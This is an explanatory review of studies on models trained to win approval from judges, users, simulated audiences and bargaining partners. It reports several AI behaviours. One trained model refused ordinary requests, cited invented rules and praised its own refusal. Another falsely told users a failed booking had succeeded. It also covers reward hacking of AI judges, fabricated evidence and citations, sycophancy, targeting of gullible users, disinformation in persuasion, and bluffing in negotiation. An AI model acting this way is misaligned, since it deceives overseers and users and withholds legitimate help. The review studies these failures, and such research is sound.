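After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many people began using AI to win approval for their complaints to the CFPB. By March 2024, an AI detector classed 9.8% of the complaints as probably written with AI. These complaints succeeded more often, but a widely repeated figure for the difference is probably wrong. A survey by Jones and Bergen (2024), *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, gives success rates of 56% for probable AI complaints and 37% for human ones, which come from a draft by Shin and Kim (2023), *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment*.

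The draft's regression implies a smaller gap than the draft reports. The log-odds of relief are −0.551 for human complaints, a probability of 36.6%. They are 0.297 higher for AI complaints, which gives −0.254, or 43.7%. The draft's figure of 56.3% corresponds to log-odds of +0.254, so Shin and Kim seem to have dropped a minus sign.

The final version, *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), covers a longer period and reports that 49.3% of probable AI complaints won relief, compared with 39.9% of probable human ones. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues also looked for differences in AI use that were unrelated to the individual complaint. They used how many households in the customer's neighbourhood had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both measures predicted AI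 use after ChatGPT came out, and neither predicted relief before then. From these differences, they estimate that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that neither measure affected relief in some other way after 2022, which the earlier data support but can't prove.

Shin and colleagues then tested whether presentation alone could have this effect. They had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, without changing the facts. In one experiment, 301 people rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the edited complaints about 0.31 points higher than the originals. A second group of 303 people, all with experience in finance, rated them 0.32 points higher. A third experiment used different complaints and kept the edited versions to the original length. The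 difference there was 0.17 points, so part of the effect in the first two may have come from length.

The experiments are good evidence that presentation matters, but they can't show whether the edits informed readers or merely impressed them. Editing for any one quality also improved the other two. A clear letter can help a complaint handler notice a valid claim they would otherwise have missed, which would raise t, the success rate of deserving complaints. A professional tone can make any claim sound more credible, which would raise both t and f. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know which complaints deserved compensation, and neither the records nor the experiments establish that. In Cai and colleagues' tests of AI judges, explanations helped wrong answers about as much as right ones.

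The change may still be an improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the people who turned to AI would otherwise have been less likely to win relief. If their complaints were equally good but less well written, AI corrected an unfairness already in the records. But the companies' earlier decisions would then be poor training labels, because they partly reflected how well customers could write.

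Companies can also use AI to decide complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Colin Priest (2026) tested three AI systems on complaints from the same database. Two language models were told to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, imitating people of different ages, regions, education levels and social backgrounds, while keeping every fact. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to these changes in style. The average chance of a payment differed by at most half a percentage point between social groups. Even so, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about payment 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites accidentally changed a fact, but the inconsistency remained among rewrites in which two independent AI auditors found no important changes.

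The systems' sensitivity to facts gives little protection during training. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, here several letters about one complaint. If the model keeps to the facts, all the letters contain the same ones, and any difference in reward comes from the wording or from chance. If it doesn't, inventing facts raises the reward most. Priest measured the systems' response to facts partly by adding a documented bank error and a financial loss to real complaints. The systems received only the text, so an invented error would have had the same effect as a real one.

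### What a price measures

When two parties bargain, the result depends largely on what each would do without a deal. Suppose the owner of a used car has another offer of $6,000, and the buyer could get an equally good car elsewhere for $8,000. Any price between those two leaves both better off than walking away. Economists often write the agreed price as

price = s + β × (b − s)

where s is the least the seller will accept, b is the most the buyer will pay, and β, between 0 and 1, is the seller's bargaining power. With equal power, β is 0.5 and the car sells for $7,000. If the seller then receives a rival offer of $7,500, the price rises to $7,750, although nothing about the car has changed. If the seller urgently needs the money and β falls to 0.2, the original price falls to $6,400.

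None of these prices is more correct than the others. In a market with many buyers and sellers, competition narrows the gap between s and b, and the price becomes a useful guide to what people will pay for such a car. What they will pay still reflects their preferences and alternatives, and a single negotiation with a wide gap is weak evidence even of those.

Lawsuits that settle mix the two kinds of outcome. In the earlier example, a plaintiff and defendant who agree that the chance of winning is 95% could settle anywhere between $80,000 and $110,000. The strength of the case determines where that range lies, but the amount within it depends on bargaining power. A repeat player that can afford to wait will usually do better than someone with medical bills to pay. If a trial cost each side $40,000 and the judgment stayed the same, the range would widen to between $55,000 and $135,000, and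 the settlement would be even weaker evidence of the merits.

A completed deal shows that both sides preferred it to what they believed their alternatives were. Those beliefs can be false, and a negotiator can profit from creating false ones. If the buyer believes the seller has a rival offer of $7,500, the price rises by $750, whether or not the offer exists. A model rewarded for the price gets the same reward whether it finds a rival buyer or invents one in a single sentence.

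## What do models learn when they are rewarded for convincing a judge?

Polished complaints win relief more often, but that doesn't prove that a model trained on such decisions would learn to polish its letters instead of finding better grounds. To test this, researchers train a model on a task with an answer key, which they hide from the judge. They then use the key to check whether the model's answers improved or the judge just rated them more highly. When the model has no opponent, the set-up is more like an approval than a trial.

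### Human judges with three minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test with people as the final judges, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, the model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. In the other, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

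People are too slow to score every attempt during training, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such stories and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests on average. The correlation between this rule and people's judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's judgements.

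After the model was trained, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. They could read the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

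| | Reading, reward from evaluations of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

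Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and the evidence looked convincing even when the model had invented it or quoted it selectively. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

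Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward caused the problem, not training itself. Inspecting a model's internal activity may not catch the problem. One such method almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing when the flaws came from training on the imperfect reward.

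### When neither the model nor the judge has the facts

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, reports problems in this experiment's code, which the three found when they set out to build on it. During training, the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the average story has about 5,000. They had the AI model GPT-4o check whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and it judged that it was not in about 86–88% of examples. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

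Under these conditions, the model usually can't find out the answer and the judge has little basis for telling correct answers from false ones, so training can reward little besides better arguments. When Fluri and colleagues reran the original training, their models picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer model that could read longer texts, and they also instructed it to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In another run, they kept the newer model and instructions but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen. The full stories therefore seem to account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model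 or its instructions.

This replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and nobody measured whether it had. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions. But Fluri and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

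Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the post that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, and that many developers cut long inputs because they lack the computing power to process them. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Their critics object that the paper doesn't mention the missing text and presents the training as standard practice, but they accept the general claim that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

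The reading result is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a competent developer would let a model read the story it has to answer questions about. It is better evidence about judges who lack the facts, as journal referees and complaint handlers often do. But applicants usually know the facts, and neither team trained a model that had the full story against a judge that didn't.

### A model that judges its own answers

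Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a judge that had all the information it needed. A small Qwen3 model, with four billion parameters, wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem in its training set and then judged them itself, without the answer key. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely. Zhou also imposed an answer format that left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left plenty of errors for the judge to miss.

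After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. (The later figures are averages over three training runs.) The earlier formula, W = qt + (1 − q)f, shows what share of the wrong answers, f, must have passed. The smallest possible share comes from assuming that the judge accepted every correct answer, so that t = 1. With the acceptance rate W rounded to 0.94 and the accuracy q to 0.20,

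f ≥ (0.94 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.925

At least 92.5% of the wrong answers must have passed, or 92.2% using the unrounded averages. Zhou also measured this share directly in the mildest of the three runs, where it rose from 65.1% to 90.6%.

The starting figures help explain why training had this effect. At first, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Raising accuracy by one percentage point would have added 0.003 to the average reward, while getting the judge to accept one more percentage point of the wrong answers would have added 0.008. By the end of training, the gap between the two acceptance rates had shrunk from 31 points to 6, and another point of accuracy would have added less than 0.001.

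Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. This time the gap between the judge's opinion and the truth stayed the same, which suggests that rewarding the judge's decisions had caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only about three points, so being right was hard to learn in this format whatever the reward.

Judges that were not used in training also accepted more wrong answers. In the mildest run, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a judge from Meta's Llama family, from 76% to 92% for one from Google's Gemma family, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen3 judge more than three times the size of the model. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer, 55% of wrong answers passed, up from 44% before training.

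Zhou then made this unanimous approval the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge that Zhou had kept out of training also rose, from 56% to 85%. The judges evidently shared some weaknesses, even though different companies had built them.

The damage depends on how often the model is wrong. The judge's acceptance rate can't exceed the true accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, 1 − q, because correct answers that pass don't add to the gap. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it began at 84% accuracy, and training produced a gap of less than nine percentage points. On a set of factual questions, where the model began at 89%, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. Even at low accuracy, a larger Gemma model showed the inflation in only three of five training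 runs.

The gap between a judge's approval and true success can also widen without any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each coding problem and kept the one the judge liked best. The gap was 59 points, compared with 20 when the model wrote only one program, while true success rose from 27% to 29%. A law firm that generated 16 briefs and filed the one an AI judge preferred would be selecting for the judge's errors in the same way.

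### Why committing to an answer first helps

Zhou tested two ways to make the judge accept fewer wrong answers. When the judge was told to work the problem out again and reject the answer if in doubt, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on 128 problems. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2%, although it could see the model's answer in both versions.

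A judge that works out its own answer independently will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge got about 93% of the problems right when it solved them alone, so the ceiling is about 7%. When told to recompute, it had a false acceptance rate of 71.9%, about ten times that ceiling, so it can't have been working independently. The answer it was shown must have influenced its calculation. A Llama judge improved in much the same way, to a false acceptance rate of 3.5%.

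Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and a program checked whether the two answers matched. Over three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model no longer gained anything by bluffing. However, the model didn't become noticeably more accurate.

However, the judge here was far better at the task than the model it judged (93% against 20%), because only the model had to use the restrictive format. Developers most need help when the judge is the weaker of the two. In the coding tasks, committing to its own solution first made a very small judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an eight-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap between approval and true success from 38 points to 23, which is still large.

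The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Legal briefs are harder to compare this way, because two good briefs for the same client might have hardly a sentence in common.

### Judges that reason before they score

For open-ended work, a developer can instead have the judge write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general chatbot requests such as writing an essay. They had no answer key, so they used scores from 0 to 9 given by a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, some with written reasoning and some without. Then they trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

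Most models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got full marks from those judges, but the large judge's scores for them rose and then fell. Using a bigger non-reasoning judge only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the large judge's scores kept rising, and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Judged by these scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

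Liu and colleagues then read the responses. One model, based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 or so responses they inspected, and the large judge gave it high marks.

The tactic also worked on a judge that was not involved in the training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, this small model scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's much stronger o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 86.2%, almost level with o3. Liu and colleagues rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to include warnings about the pattern, but the judge still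 failed to detect it.

Ordinary tests had given little warning that the judges would have very different effects as rewards. The largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 for agreement with the large judge and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. Such tests use responses that nobody had optimised to fool the judge, so they can't measure how accurate a judge will be once a model learns to exploit its mistakes.

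The reasoning judges raised the large judge's scores this far only if they had learned from its written reasoning. Those that had learned only from whether their scores matched the large judge's led to the same rise and fall as the non-reasoning judges. Imitating the large judge's reasoning may also have passed on its blind spots, so that whatever fooled the small judge fooled the large one too, but Liu and colleagues did not test this directly. A developer who checks one AI judge with a stronger one should at least read some of the outputs, because both scores can rise while the work becomes useless.

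### Rewarding the look of legal writing

Judges often respond to surface features, such as citations and length. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested an extreme case by removing the judge and rewarding such features directly. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, including hearsay and personal jurisdiction. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

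Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, the same as guessing, to 7.2%. Most of this fall came from responses without a properly formatted answer, which counted as incorrect. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%.

The model may have run out of room to answer. It could write at most 256 tokens and had to put its answer at the end, but the reward kept increasing with length past that limit. In the second half of training, its responses averaged 250 tokens, so many were probably cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether this happened or the model learned to avoid answering. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit would settle the question.

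When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But it gave only about 35 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 79%. In a smaller test from the same training run, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's legal ability changed, and Sahoo and Shenk ran the training only once, on one model.

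They also prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under this kind of reward. The reward ignores the answer, so leaving it out does not lower the score, and a short response that just gives the answer scores badly. The proof would not apply to a judge who rejects any brief without a conclusion, as almost any real judge would.

The citations, which rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per response, are more relevant to real courts. In the smaller test, a program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed a format check. Some resembled famous cases with part of the name wrong or missing, but the program had shortened some names, so Sahoo and Shenk don't say how many cases the model invented. A judge who checks only whether a citation looks right will reward a fictitious case as readily as a real one.

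### Users who reward agreement

Millions of people also judge chatbots in everyday use by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. It had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

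The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later said this was the wrong decision. Users' approval had shaped both the training and the decision to release, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well with those users.

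This evidence comes from a real product, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its account doesn't include a comparison without the user ratings. Other research makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after training on human preferences, possibly because people had preferred answers that agreed with them.

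*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test on a working chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned users to an ordinary version or to one of two versions trained to attract "love" reactions, one more strongly than the other. Each version received at least a million prompts. Users left more "love" reactions when the training emphasized them more. But the version with the strongest emphasis also started ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to a friendly goodbye.

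Users can also give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that the AI might be undermining people's ability to judge or decide for themselves. Conversations with moderate or severe signs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The comparison involved no training, but it shows that a reward based on those ratings would favour such conversations.

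In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on user ratings, with other AI models playing the users. In one setting, users asked a small Llama model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to persuade the user not to travel. In another setting, users told the model about a harmful habit and rewarded it for encouraging the habit, which it learned to do.

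Most real people would not reward that kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour almost only in them. It lost no reward by treating the other 98% well, because it could give each group what that group rewarded. A model trained on verdicts could likewise learn to make misleading arguments only to credulous judges, if it had information about who would decide the case. Ordinary RLHF with paid annotators carries less of this risk, since the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

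The simulated users were gullible by design, so these results can't show how often real users would reward manipulation. They are better evidence of how hard manipulation is to correct. In the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to change the behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could make a developer think the problem had gone away.

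They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

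## What do models learn when they are rewarded for sales, votes or negotiated gains?

Shoppers, voters and people haggling over a price decide what to buy, whom to support or what to pay. They don't have to decide whether a message is true, and a false one may change their choice as easily as a true one. The reward therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on these choices has become less honest. That requires a separate measurement, which few of the studies below included.

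### Training on the choices of a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different characters, each of whom read both messages and chose one. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not check the claims in them. The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce the message most characters preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. The other method, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the characters had thought of both messages. El and Zou trained the model on 1,024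 items per task and tested it on another 1,024.

According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales, vote share and engagement figures come from contests between the trained model and its untrained version, where 50% would be a tie, so a 6.3% increase in sales means that the characters chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

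The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which had 5.7% more deceptive marketing. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. The 4.9% vote share gain also comes from Llama, but the 22.3% and 12.5% increases come from a Qwen model that gained only 2.4 points of vote share. The table shows each gain next to the change in the same model.

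| Task and what the check flagged | Model and method | Win rate against untrained self | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
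| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

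The large percentages mostly describe changes in small numbers. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran each check three times, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%. The 188.6% rise is better supported, from about 17 posts to 49, and all three checks agree closely. But Llama's disinformation on social media fell by between 15% and 29% while its engagement rose.

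The share of campaign statements with populist language rose from 23–27% to 24–30%. Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour stayed below 2%.

### What the checks counted

GPT-4o flagged text as disinformation if it contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the source text. This check catches one of the paper's examples, a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. It would also flag a correct number that the model writing the post had learned in training, and miss a false claim without numbers. For populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which can appear in a truthful statement.

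The check on sales pitches tested whether the text would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct. This is an odd test for a sales pitch, which can invent a feature without recommending such conduct. In the paper's example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

To validate each check, people reviewed ten messages it had flagged and ten it had not. For sales, they agreed with eight of the flags and all ten passes. Ten passes are too few to rule out a lot of missed deception. If 5% of the unflagged pitches were misleading, which would be about twice as many as GPT-4o flagged, a sample of ten would include none of them 60% of the time.

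El and Zou repeated the training with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The results with this audience are better evidence about sales than the headline figure. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and each of the three checks after training gave a higher rate than any of the three before it.

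The repeated checks measure GPT-4o's inconsistency, not how much the results would vary across training runs. El and Zou also compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages might also have drifted from its instructions, so without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the change the audience's preferences caused.

### Deception explains little of the gain

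The extra deception was too rare to account for most of the extra sales and votes. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches flagged as deceptive rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would explain only 0.16 points of the 5.9-point rise in the win rate. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation explains at most 1.6 points of the 7.5-point rise. Unless the checks missed a lot of deception, the characters must have been responding mainly to something else.

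One plausible explanation is that they liked specific, vivid writing. A model that learns to be specific when its source is vague will sometimes make up the specifics. The invented silicone fits this explanation, though El and Zou didn't test it. If the explanation is right, a reward for sales can make a model less honest even when lying barely helps it sell, because nothing in the reward discourages lying. A developer could then also remove the false claims without losing much of the gain.

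### From simulated shoppers to real ones

The 20 characters' taste in sales pitches resembled that of real people, even though some came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated audience chose it in 55.9%.

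This is good evidence that the gain in appeal carries over to people, but it provides very little evidence about deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained descriptions would have contained a flagged claim. The participants also bought nothing, so they couldn't discover that a case wasn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

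They also point out that people may increasingly leave shopping to AI assistants. A sales model trained on a simulated audience would then write for much the same kind of reader once deployed as it did in training.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured how persuasive the models were and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of their claims. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Both increased persuasion more than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model did.

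One of the training methods comes close to a reward for winning votes. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the most persuasive of several candidates.

The most persuasive methods got the models to produce more facts and evidence, or at least more statements that sounded like them. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade by providing information, for example, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

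This drop in accuracy is much larger than any in *Moloch's Bargain*, and it comes from conversations with people. A model that fits many claims into a short conversation may run out of true ones to make, so the drop does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. But a developer who rewarded a model for changing attitudes would get the inaccuracy whatever its cause.

### Right and wrong answers to a quiz

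Quiz answers, unlike many political opinions, can be marked right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone, and the others chatted during the quiz with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the persuader's assigned answer.

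| Persuader | Chose the correct answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |

The first column is t and the second is f, as defined earlier. Claude did better than the human persuaders on both, but its advantage was three times as large for wrong answers. The quiz takers' discrimination, t − f, was 50 points with human persuaders and 43 with Claude. People already accepted most of the correct answers, which left less room for improvement on those, so the difference needn't mean that Claude was especially good at deception.

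Some people who chose a wrong answer would have done so without any persuasion. Still, compared with people who took the quiz alone, Claude significantly lowered accuracy when it argued for wrong answers and raised it when it argued for correct ones. The researchers' analysis of the chats suggests that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction, which a model can do whether the answer it argues for is right or wrong.

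Nobody trained Claude on these outcomes, so the experiment shows what behavior a reward for persuasion would favor, but not what a model would learn from that reward. Claude's persuasiveness may also be limited, since it declined over repeated interactions while the human persuaders' did not. A customer who deals with the same model every week may learn to distrust it, but a voter who reads one campaign message or a juror who hears one case does not have that chance.

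### Learning to bargain

Developers can reward a negotiator for the price it agrees to or for the value of what it gets, even though a deal is neither true nor false.

An early example is *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook. Two agents divided a set of books, hats and balls, which were worth different points to each agent, and neither could see the other's values. The model first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against a copy of itself, with the points it won as the reward. It sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so it could "concede" it later. Nobody had programmed this tactic, but people use it too, so the model may have learned it from them. Lewis and colleagues described examples but did not report how often this happened.

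More recent agents bargain in ordinary language over real products. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to act as a buyer, using GRPO and 802 products from Amazon. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price P, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

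With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns a reward of 0.75. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. It soon learned to open so low that many sellers refused to deal. It then raised its offers, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of the possible deals. The researchers attribute this last stage to better persuasion. That is an inference, because they tracked offers, prices and conversation length, but not what the buyer said.

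By the end of training, the buyer's average reward on new products had risen from 0.01 to 0.77. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model in general, scored 0.40. The training also helped against a seller the buyer had not faced before. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer scored 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

A second study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained the same kind of model as a seller. It had seven messages to divide between three buyers, and its reward was its profit as a share of the gap between its cost and the list price. After training, it closed 83% of negotiations and kept 70% of that gap when it made a deal, while GPT-5.1 closed 68% and kept 18%. The trained seller also learned to identify the buyer with the largest budget, who accounted for 99.5% of its deals. *Learning to Sell* (2026) extends the approach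 to sellers with several products and reports similar gains over much larger models.

### Bluffs that nobody counted

The two studies call their rewards verifiable because a program can compute them from the price, but the program doesn't check anything the agents say. Neither study lists honesty among its measures, but both show negotiations in which the trained agent makes a false statement.

In one negotiation, the buyer has a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that lists at $70 and costs the seller $23.24. The untrained model offers $50, then truthfully says that $56 is its maximum. It pays $56 and earns a reward of 0. The trained model offers $10, then $25, then $30, and bluffs: "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." It had just noted in its private reasoning that $35 would be within its budget. The seller accepts $30, and the model earns a reward of 0.79.

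In the other, the seller has a stroller accessory that cost it $18.75 and has a list price of $34.99. It tells one buyer, "I cannot accept less than list price", and tells another that it can't go below $34.99. It then sells to the first buyer for $32.50. The untrained seller got $19.

These are single examples, and training isn't their only cause. The buyer's prompt included an instruction to pay as little as possible and a sample message that began by pleading a tight budget. Many people also consider bluffing about one's limit an accepted part of negotiating. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, for instance, don't ordinarily treat a statement about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact.

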